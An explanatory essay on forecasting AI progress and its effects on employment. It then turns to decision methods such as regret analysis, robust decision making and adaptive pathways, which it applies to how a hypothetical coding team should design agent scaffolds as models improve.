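Assuming that a test score applies directly to work inside an organisation tends to make forecasts too high. The error is largest for tasks that need background knowledge or judgment, or that take a long time to check, and at 80% success it can exceed a factor of 30. Forecasts tend to be too low when people assume that today's failures will last, as with the Remote Labor Index and the 2025 trial of developers. Forecasts based on scores are much safer for self-contained work that is quick to check.

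The coding team's problem is somewhere in between. A program can check whether the customer's code works at the end of a session, but remembering why an earlier fix failed depends on details of that customer's project. The team could estimate the difference itself by saving a set of long sessions, with the customers' permission, and running each new model on the same jobs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-5.6 Sol repeats a failed fix in 40% of those sessions and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. On OpenAI's test of finding a passage in a very long text, the error rate fell about sevenfold, from 26.2% to 3.7%, while the team's own failure rate would have fallen only 1.6-fold. The public test also has little room left for improvement, so even a perfect score from the next model would be of little use in predicting how much the remaining 25% will fall.

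## Forecasts of AI's effect on employment

Suppose the coding team charges its customers for each programmer who uses the assistant. Its revenue then depends on how many programmers those customers employ. To predict that number, even if the team knew exactly how well next year's model would do programmers' work, it would still have to forecast how many firms will adopt the model, whether cheaper software will increase demand for software, and whether new tasks will appear for programmers to do.

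### From capability to jobs

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers by automating their tasks, but it can also increase demand for workers by making them more productive.

Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people, and AI lets each of them do 1.5 times as much work. If employers pass the whole saving on to customers, the price of the work falls by a third. How much more of it customers then want depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Demand grows by a factor of 1.5^ε, and each person does 1.5 times as much, so

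new employment = 1,000 × 1.5^(ε − 1)

With the same AI, the occupation shrinks to about 816 people if the elasticity is 0.5 and grows to about 1,225 if it is 1.5. Payroll processing may be close to the first case, since a firm doesn't pay its staff more often when payroll becomes cheaper. Software could be closer to the second.

Adoption determines how quickly these changes happen. If AI affects only a fifth of the work in the first year, the occupation loses about 37 jobs or gains about 45, and either change is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. New tasks can also change the result. If checking AI output creates work for 100 people, the first case ends with a loss of 84 jobs instead of 184. The formula no longer applies once AI can do the whole job without a person, because extra demand then creates no jobs in that occupation.

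Adoption of generative AI is well under way, but its effects are still limited. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Of those users, 31%, or about one in five firms of that size, said they had already seen productivity gains. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports that 35.9% of workers in Canada had used generative AI at work in the year before March 2026. The share was 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services and 16.3% in hotels and restaurants.

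### Three well-known warnings

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels and used it to score 702 occupations by how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each needs. They classed occupations that scored above 70% as high risk. The only timeframe they gave was "perhaps a decade or two".

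In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that computers would be technically able to do nearly half of US jobs. They said they were not predicting how many jobs employers would actually automate, but many people took the estimate as a forecast that those jobs would disappear. US payrolls grew by about 20 million over the next ten years, which contradicts that forecast but not the estimate.

Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking of occupations is easier to check, and parts of it now look wrong. It gave developers of application software about a 4% chance of automation, but *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) places software development among the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Someone who used the ranking to choose a safe career could have picked one of the first to be affected.

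Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

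Radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, so software that reads scans well doesn't do their whole job. Quicker readings can lead doctors to order more scans. A medical student in 2016 needed to know how many radiologists hospitals would want in the 2020s and 2030s, but Hinton's forecast covered only one of a radiologist's tasks.

The most prominent recent warning came in May 2025, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The time limit makes this easier to check than Frey and Osborne's estimate, but the five-year period doesn't end until May 2030. Amodei said only that this "could" happen and gave no probability.

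### What economists expect

The most detailed set of forecasts is in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute with economists from several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Most of the 4,866 experts invited didn't complete it, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those invited.

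Everyone forecast the US economy twice, once taking everything into account and once under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
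- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and it can write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

In the scenarios, an ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. They describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45% and the rapid one 13%. Some of these estimates may already be too cautious. In November 2026, the best agent matched professionals on 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, although many of those projects don't involve software.

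The table shows median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the average annual increase in gross domestic product (GDP) over the preceding five years. The participation rate, which was about 62% in early 2026, is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid scenario | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
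| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

For 2030, economists expected economic growth of 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, and labour force participation of 61% overall and about 59% in the rapid scenario. The differences are modest, given that machines outperform people at most things in the rapid scenario. The economists' most common explanation was that adoption is slow and uneven, as it was with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

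Growth in the rapid scenario is one percentage point higher than in the economists' overall forecast, which would make the economy 25% larger by 2050.

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for roughly 10 million lost jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Labor force participation falls to 55.0% in that scenario, compared with 59.2% in the slow one, where AI should matter little. Applied to 270 million adults, the 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which they round down. They warn that the scenarios could also differ in other ways, so the figure doesn't isolate AI's effect.

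Economists expected an unemployment rate of 5% in 2030, or 6% in the rapid scenario, well below Amodei's 10–20%. People who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so AI could put millions out of work without a comparable rise in the unemployment rate.

There is a great deal of uncertainty around these medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions for the rapid scenario, the result was about a one-in-seven chance that the participation rate would be below 45% in 2050.

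### Disagreement about AI's speed and about its effects

Economists can give different growth forecasts because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. To measure both kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' forecasts into one distribution and divided its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts.

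| Source of the variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about effects at a given speed | 78.7% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects at a given speed | 16.1% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI's speed | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI's speed | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Excluding individual uncertainty, views on AI's effects account for at least 98% of the disagreement, and views on its speed account for less than 2%. In an earlier analysis, the economist Tom Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about AI rather than economics.

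The contrast may be less sharp than this, because participants gave full ranges only for their overall forecasts and the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues therefore had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, which makes people who disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate seem to disagree about its effects. This probably matters little for growth in 2030. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. Since median growth was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, that difference would change a growth forecast by only about 0.3 percentage points, roughly half the typical difference between economists who agreed on how fast AI would progress.

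Participants may also have imagined different AI abilities under the same label. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. Few participants may have held the most extreme views on how fast AI will progress. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which could have moved forecasts closer to past values.

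Even so, the result means that capability forecasts are of limited use to anyone planning around the economy. If an economist could learn today whether progress by 2030 will be rapid, the standard deviation of the growth forecast would fall, on average, only from about 1.49 points to 1.46. If the economist learned that progress will be rapid, it would rise to 1.98 points, because economists are least sure what very capable AI would do.

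The speed of AI progress matters so little partly because the economists thought rapid progress was unlikely. If they had given it even odds, the same figures imply that speed would still account for only about 8% of the variance in 2030 growth.

### The data of 2026

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

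Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

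Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

The gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by about 4 points over the next 11 months, slightly slower than its average rate since ChatGPT's release, even though AI models improved enormously during those months. If employment of young people in exposed jobs keeps falling at its average pace since 2022, it will be about 22% below its starting level by Amodei's deadline. Exposed occupations aren't quite the same as white-collar ones, but the decline would have to speed up greatly for half of those jobs to disappear.

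The French results are similar in some ways. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

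Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

### Why the studies differ

The American study compares occupations, so anything else that affects AI-exposed occupations differently from others can look like an effect of AI. Critics challenged the study as soon as its first version appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). One rival explanation is the rise in US interest rates in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI hardly changed.

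Education matters much more. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the estimated decline for young workers from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is better if something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may affect graduates precisely because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the larger figure is better.

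The pandemic also distorts the starting point. In 2020, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose sharply relative to the least exposed, then began to fall back before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The relative gain was gone by then, so the end of the boom can't easily explain the further fall since.

The ADP firms may not be typical either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but about 2 points in a national survey, which was within the survey's margin of error. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources were similar, at 23 and 21 points. ADP's sample contains few very small firms, so it would miss young people who found work at start-ups.

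Comparing employment across occupations can exaggerate AI's effect when workers move between them. Suppose occupations exposed to AI and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and five move from the first group to the second. The exposed group now employs 95 and the other 105, a gap of almost 10%, although total employment has not changed.

The French hiring figures have a different weakness, because hiring can fall while employment stays the same. An office of 100 people that loses 20 a year must hire 20 to stay the same size. If people become reluctant to change jobs and only 15 leave, it hires 15, which is a 25% drop in hiring with no change in the number of staff. Fewer French contracts were ending, so this could explain part of the fall. It can't fully explain the American result, because the number of young people in exposed jobs itself fell there.

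Comparing firms that use AI with those that don't, as the French study also did, avoids some of the problems of comparing occupations. But growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide any jobs AI replaced. Adopters may also take business from their competitors, in which case the jobs disappear at firms that don't use AI. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link between the decline and whether their employers had adopted AI.

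The Canadian finding suggests that not every fall in youth hiring should be blamed on AI, but it doesn't rule out an effect on a small group. In the American data, young people in exposed jobs made up less than 6% of all workers in 2022. An 11% fall in that group changes total employment by only about 0.6%, which a study of broad effects could easily miss.

Employers' explanations for redundancies are not reliable evidence of whether AI caused them. DG Trésor notes that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

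### One, three and ten years ahead

An employer can reasonably assume that total employment in most occupations will change by a few per cent at most over one year, because even the occupations most exposed to AI in the ADP data grew slightly over three and a half years. Entry-level hiring is less secure. The coding team can plan on its customers having about as many programmers next autumn as now, though perhaps fewer junior ones.

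AI could raise or lower employment in any one occupation over three years, and firms' own expectations are mixed. Genre and Parpais report that French firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years. In a euro-area survey described by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. The team would be unwise to sign a three-year contract whose value depends on the number of programmers, since it doesn't know whether cheaper software will increase or reduce that number.

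An official planning for 2030 can treat the economists' forecast of 5–6% unemployment as the most likely outcome, but shouldn't treat it as an upper limit. The economists have no track record of forecasting the effects of AI this capable, and they say they are very unsure about those effects.

No ten-year forecast of employment in an occupation is reliable enough to plan around, including a forecast of no change. Demography is more predictable, because almost everyone who will be of working age in 2036 has already been born. Even in the scenario of slow AI progress, economists expected labor force participation to fall by almost 3 percentage points by 2050, mostly for reasons other than AI. Officials can plan now for the part of that decline that AI doesn't cause.

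## Choosing a design when the forecast is uncertain

A forecast is accurate enough for a decision if a better one would lead to the same choice. The coding team can't predict how many programmers its customers will employ in three years, but it needs that forecast much less if it charges per session instead of per programmer.

### A worked example

Suppose the team can build its next product in three ways. A heavy scaffold surrounds the model with a lot of software (prompts, tools, checks, memory) to make up for what the model can't do alone. A thin design has little such software and relies on the next model being better. A modular design has parts the team can replace one at a time as models change. The table gives invented figures for what each design would earn over the product's life, in units of $100,000.

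| Design | Progress stalls | Trend holds | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy scaffold | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Thin design | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Modular design | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let p be the probability that progress stalls. Suppose that if it doesn't stall, the trend is twice as likely to hold as a breakthrough is to occur. The average earnings are then

heavy = 8p + 2(1 − p)

thin = p + 7.67(1 − p)

modular = 6

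The thin design is best if the chance of a stall is below 25%, the modular design from 25% to 67%, and the heavy scaffold above that. The team only needs to know which of these ranges the probability is in. For example, two colleagues who put it at 30% and 60% should both choose the modular design.

A wrong estimate also does little harm when the true chance of a stall is near a boundary between designs. If the true chance is 30% and the team believes it is 20%, it will choose the thin design and earn 5.67 on average instead of 6. If the true chance is 60%, the team will earn only 3.67 on average with the same design.

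Even a crude estimate can therefore be useful. By Lindy's law, the trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years and a 30% chance of ending within three. At those odds, the thin design is slightly better for a product the team will replace within two years, and the modular design is slightly better for one it must keep for three.

The boundaries also depend on the other guesses. If the modular design earned 5 instead of 6, it would be best only when the chance of a stall was between 40% and 50%. The team may therefore gain as much from estimating its building costs carefully as from forecasting AI progress better.

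### What a better forecast is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Suppose the team gives a stall a 40% chance, the trend 40% and a breakthrough 20%. Its best choice is then the modular design, which earns 6. If the team could find out which future was coming, it would pick the best design each time and earn an average of 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.8. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 1.8, or $180,000.

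All of that value comes from learning whether progress will stall. The thin design is best both if the trend holds and if there is a breakthrough, so finding out which of those two to expect would have no value for this team because it wouldn't change their choice.

Real forecasters make mistakes. Suppose one predicts either "stall" or "no stall" and is right equally often in both cases.

| How often the forecaster is right | Value to the team |
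|---|---|
| 60% | $0 |
| 70% | $10,000 |
| 80% | $56,000 |
| 90% | $118,000 |
| 100% | $180,000 |

A forecaster who is right 60% of the time isn't accurate enough to help this team choose a design. A prediction of "no stall" lowers the chance of a stall from 40% to 31%, and a prediction of "stall" raises it to 50%, but the modular design is best in both cases. The forecaster would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for either prediction to change the decision.

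The same 60% forecaster would be worth $25,000 to a team that initially put the chance of a stall at 25%. At that probability, the thin and modular designs earn the same on average, so even weak evidence is enough to choose between them.

### Choosing by regret

If the team can't agree on any probability, it can compare designs by regret, which is the difference between what a design earns in a given future and what the best design for that future would have earned. If progress stalls, the thin design earns 1 and the heavy scaffold would have earned 8, so the thin design's regret is 7. Its regret is zero in the other two futures. The largest regret is 9 for the heavy scaffold and 3 for the modular design, both after a breakthrough. A team that wants to minimize its largest regret therefore chooses the modular design.

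### Lifetime, reversibility and the cost of waiting

A design is safer if it proves worth the effort within the period that forecasts cover well, which is about a year for benchmark scores. Some software is worth the effort so quickly that the decision to build it hardly depends on a forecast. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told the podcast Lightcone (2026) that he wrote its "plan mode" in about 30 minutes on a Sunday night. Plan mode adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to write code yet. Cherny expected it to have a limited lifespan, but he was starting about 80% of his own sessions in it. That much use easily justified half an hour's work, even if a newer model soon made plan mode unnecessary.

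The official drafting a rule that takes effect in three years can't count on early benefits, so it matters more whether the government can change the rule later. Being able to change a design can be worth as much as a good forecast. Suppose the coding team finds a way to convert the thin design if progress stalls, so that it then earns 5 instead of 1. The thin design would be better than the modular one whenever the chance of a stall is below 62.5%, instead of below 25%. For a team that puts the chance at 40%, the ability to convert is worth $60,000, slightly more than the forecaster who is right 80% of the time.

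The team could also wait for more information, but it would lose sales. If each month of delay costs $50,000, waiting six months costs $300,000, which is more than even perfect foresight is worth. Even if AI progress stopped completely, the team would need about six months to detect it from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it shouldn't wait to find out whether AI has reached a plateau. It could sensibly wait two weeks for a model already announced, because it can test that model on the day it comes out.

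### Scenario planning

In scenario planning, a group picks two important uncertainties and draws them as crossing axes to form four quadrants. The group then describes a future for each quadrant, decides what early signs would point to each, and looks for actions that make sense in all four.

O'Reilly worked through an example about AI and jobs in 2026. One axis was how much and how fast AI changes the economy, and the other was whether companies use it mainly to cut costs or to do more. In the quadrant called the Slow Squeeze, companies adopt AI gradually to save money, and there are slightly fewer entry-level jobs each year. In the Great Transformation, they adopt it quickly and create new industries. The payments company Block's decision to cut 40% of its staff was a sign of one future, and a 56% wage premium for workers with AI skills was a sign of another.

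For all four futures, O'Reilly advised business leaders to ask what they can do now that they couldn't before. This advice is more helpful to a software company than to a payroll processor, whose customers won't buy much more however cheap the work becomes.

In their earlier article, O'Reilly and Loukides gave a strategy for each of ten "what if" questions. If language models plateau, they recommend systems that combine those models with ordinary code, databases and small specialised models. If the investment bubble bursts, companies will be better off if their profits never depended on investors subsidising the price of AI.

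Each strategy fits the scenario that prompted it, so a builder still has to check how it would do in the others. A system with a lot of ordinary code around a language model resembles the heavy scaffold, which brings little return if the trend holds. Avoiding subsidised prices is safer, but a company that does so may grow more slowly than its competitors while the subsidies last.

### Robust decision making

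*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 report by Lempert, Popper and Bankes for the research organisation RAND, proposed asking which actions today will fit our long-term interests instead of what the long-term future will bring. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes using computers to test a strategy against a very large number of plausible futures. Analysts look for the conditions under which the strategy fails and use them to improve it.

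The coding team could do a small version of this in a spreadsheet. Suppose its memory system would cost $300,000 and take one to three months to build. Once built, it would save $30,000 to $100,000 a month in revenue from customers who would otherwise leave, until a new model made it unnecessary. The system would earn back its cost in four months at best (one to build it and three of savings) and 13 months at worst (three to build it and ten of savings).

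The project therefore loses money in every version if the weakness disappears within four months, and makes money in every version if it lasts more than 13 months. The team now only needs to ask its forecasters whether the weakness will last less than four months, more than 13, or somewhere in between. A forecaster who expects it to last two years and one who expects five don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should want to build.

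This helps when several people must share a decision. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that such methods can repair broken conversations between experts, decision makers and the public. People with opposite views of AI can at least agree on what would make a plan fail.

### Plans that switch at a stated signal

A builder can also plan to change course. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for doing this in problems such as flood protection, where nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Planners give each action a "sell-by date", when it will no longer meet its goals, and estimate that date under many scenarios. A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

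The planners then draw a map, like a metro map, that shows which actions remain available when an earlier one stops working. They choose signposts, which are things to monitor, and triggers, which are the monitored values at which they will act. They also take some steps now just to keep later options open.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the lower Rhine in the Netherlands. They estimated that the current water plan would be sufficient for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add about ten. They also found that some choices would rule out others. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let a large lake, the IJsselmeer, rise with it, or use large pumps to keep it at its present level. The pumps would prevent flooding, but the Dutch could no longer store more fresh water by raising the lake, a drawback that someone comparing the two options only as flood protection would miss.

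The Rhine study was an illustration with many simplifying assumptions, so it is weak evidence that such plans work better than ordinary ones. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to test, because nobody can run a competing plan in the same country over the same years.

An AI builder has an advantage here because new models arrive every few months, so the team soon learns whether its triggers were sensible. Its signpost could be the share of saved customer sessions in which the newest model repeats a failed fix. If the team's largest contracts come up for renewal in nine months and the memory system takes three months to build, the trigger must come within six months. The team could decide today to start building at that point if every model released by then still repeats failed fixes in more than 15% of sessions.

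### Hidden probabilities and the price of safety

One objection to these methods is that they still depend on probabilities but hide them in the choice of scenarios. In the worked example, a team that minimises its largest regret chooses the modular design whether the chance of a stall is 60% or 1%, but it chooses the thin design if it leaves the stall off its list. The team therefore has to judge which futures are likely enough to list, but the methods don't require it to support that judgment with a probability estimate.

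Another objection is that the regret rule can sacrifice too much for safety. Suppose the modular design earned only 2.1 in every future. Its largest regret would be 6.9, just below the thin design's 7, so the rule would rank it above the thin design, which earns 1, 7 or 9 depending on the future. No set of probabilities could justify choosing the modular design, because under any of them either the thin design or the heavy scaffold would earn at least 4.5 on average.

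The answer is to use both approaches. After finding a robust design, the team should work out which probabilities would make another design better, and ask whether anyone believes them. This immediately reveals the problem with the 2.1 design. It also replaces a vague argument about AI with a specific question, such as whether a stall is more than 25% likely. People may be able to answer that even if they can't agree on an exact figure.

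Builders who know what safety costs can reasonably differ about whether to pay for it. If the chance of a stall is 10%, the thin design earns 7 on average, and choosing the modular one lowers average earnings by $100,000. That could be worthwhile for a start-up that would go bankrupt if it earned only 1. A large company that makes dozens of such choices can absorb an occasional bad result, so it would usually do better to choose the design with the higher average.

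### Building for the next model

The best-known argument for thin designs comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argues that in AI research, general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Something similar happened in Go about 20 years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision.

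Sutton accepts that building knowledge into a method always helps in the short term, but he argues that the method later stops improving and gets in the way of better ones. Researchers make this mistake because they treat computing power as fixed, although it grows enormously in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

Whether Sutton's "bitter lesson" applies to a product depends on timing. A scaffold that earns back its cost in three months can be a good investment even if it is useless in two years. The lesson also depends on computing power continuing to get cheaper, so it is no guide if that stops. And Sutton's examples are all fields in which the general method eventually won, so they don't show how long that will take in another field.

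Anthropic's Claude Code team has a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall, and Cherny applies the lesson to products by advising founders to build for the model they expect in six months. He told Lightcone that a scaffold might improve performance by 10% or 20%, but that the next model then wipes out the gain. He said that no part of Claude Code in February 2026 was more than six months old, and that the team was adding and removing tools every couple of weeks.

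Claude Code succeeded, but it took longer than the advice suggests. Cherny began building it in September 2024. When it launched the following February, it wrote only about 10% of his code. Many of his friends noticed a big change only at the end of November 2025, 14 months after he started. The early version survived partly because colleagues found other uses for it where mistakes mattered less, such as running routine commands and writing unit tests.

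Anthropic was also able to wait because it had other income, its own engineers were the first users, and it knew more than outsiders about its next models. It benefits when customers wait for its next model instead of building something themselves. A start-up with enough money for nine months and no advance knowledge of new models should be more cautious about the same bet.

In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of Ramp, a finance software company and Anthropic customer, says Ramp tries to build for models three to six months away. Otherwise, its product may be out of date by the time it ships. The company has repeatedly removed scaffolding that newer models made unnecessary. But Sengottuvelu adds that the product also has to work today, or Ramp won't have a business.

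Cherny also made a forecast that was wrong but did little harm. In early 2025, he would have given the terminal, the plain text window in which Claude Code runs, about three more months. People were still using it a year later. He had started there because it was the cheapest option, and stayed because he thought any more elaborate interface would be obsolete within six months. The team also tried versions for the web, phones and code editors. It had spent so little on the terminal that it would have lost little if people had stopped using it, and it was still able to benefit from their continued use.

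### Scaffolds as assumptions about the model

Anthropic's engineers treat each part of a scaffold as an assumption about something the model can't do alone. Such an assumption can go out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long jobs too early as its context window filled up, so the engineers periodically cleared the window and started a fresh agent with written notes from the previous one. These resets made the system slower, more expensive and more complicated. Claude Opus 4.5, released about two months after Sonnet 4.5, didn't have the problem, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight".

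Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that an obsolete part can hold back a better model, as well as waste the money spent on it. It suggests that builders keep asking what they can stop doing. For example, builders commonly feed every result from a tool back into the model's context window. When Anthropic instead let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results first, the model's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

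However, scaffolds can add far more than Cherny's 10% or 20%. In an experiment at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games. A single agent produced something that looked right, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The engineer then used a scaffold in which one agent planned the work, another wrote the code, and a third tested the result and sent back a list of faults. This run cost over 20 times as much, but the game was playable.

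This was one comparison, judged by the person who built the scaffold, but it supports Osmani's claim in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a decent model with a great scaffold beats a great model with a bad one. This claim is compatible with Cherny's advice because Osmani compares systems at one point in time, while Cherny asks how long the advantage will last.

The same Anthropic experiment shows why it helps to remove a scaffold one part at a time. The engineer first cut out a large part of it at once, and then could neither match the original results nor tell which missing part was responsible. After that, the engineer removed parts individually. With Opus 4.6, the engineer could drop the rule that the coding agent should work on one feature at a time, and the agent then worked coherently for more than two hours. The planner had to stay, because without it the agent built a program with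 fewer features.

The testing agent was an unnecessary expense on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it was still worth its cost on harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that the record button switched on and off but did nothing else. A builder who removes a check because the average result has improved may therefore lose it on tasks that still need it.

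Published accounts of scaffolds that became obsolete are easy to find, while accounts of companies that waited too long for a better model are rare. This is only weak evidence that waiting usually works, because a team that removes old code may write about it on the company blog, but a start-up that ran out of money waiting for the right model probably won't.

### Parts that become more useful as models improve

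The context resets became useless when the weakness they made up for disappeared, but a tool that gives the model access to something it needs can become more useful as models improve. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 49% on SWE-bench Verified with only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing text. Anthropic still bases Claude Code on the same two tools, and newer models do much more with them.

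The coding team can use this distinction to design its memory system. An elaborate system that decides which details to keep would replace the model's judgment, which is improving fast. On BrowseComp, Anthropic let several models summarise their own earlier work when they ran out of space. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much it was allowed to summarise, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Some of the increase must come from better general research skills, but a team that had built its own summariser for Sonnet 4.5 would soon have had little use for it.

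A folder in which the model can write notes takes much less work to build, and better models use it better. Anthropic gave models one to use while playing Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges. This evidence comes from only one game, but a list of lessons from past failures is close to what the coding team's customers need.

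The team should also keep a complete record of each session outside the context window. Summarizing loses details permanently, and nobody knows which details a future model will be able to use. Anthropic's service for running agents stores such a record separately from the software that calls the model and from the environment where the code runs. These three parts communicate through simple, fixed interfaces, so engineers can replace one without rebuilding the others. Operating systems similarly let a program use the same command to read a file from a 1970s disk or a modern drive.

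This kind of modular design takes extra work. Anthropic began by putting everything in one container, which was simpler because there were no interfaces to design and the agent could edit files directly. Separating the parts cut the typical wait for an agent's first response by about 60%, because a session no longer had to set up a container it might not need. A builder can't count on an immediate benefit like this, but should look for one, because it makes the modular design worth having however AI develops.

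With a notes folder and a complete record, the coding team can put off the larger job of building a search system until it sees whether the next model still repeats failed fixes. The team can build the system on top of the existing record if it needs one, and has lost very little if it doesn't.

### Choices that hold up in every future

A few choices are useful whether progress stalls, continues or speeds up. The most valuable is probably for a team to have its own set of tests. The team can use them to find which parts of the scaffold to remove if models improve, and which parts to improve if they don't. Cherny has a set of problems that he gives to each new model. Ramp pays less attention to overall benchmark scores than to individual attempts, comparing what the agent did with what it should have done. It also ran new software written by Claude Fable alongside its existing system for several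 weeks to check that the new software worked.

Good tests are expensive, though. With 50 saved sessions, a fall in the rate of repeated failed fixes from 40% to 25% could easily be chance, while with 200 it almost certainly isn't. If each long session cost as much as Anthropic's music program, 200 would cost about $25,000 per model, and twice that if the team also tested each model without its scaffold. The team would also need to replace old sessions as customers' work changed. Most teams will want to run shorter sessions, and repeat the expensive ones only for models they are seriously considering.

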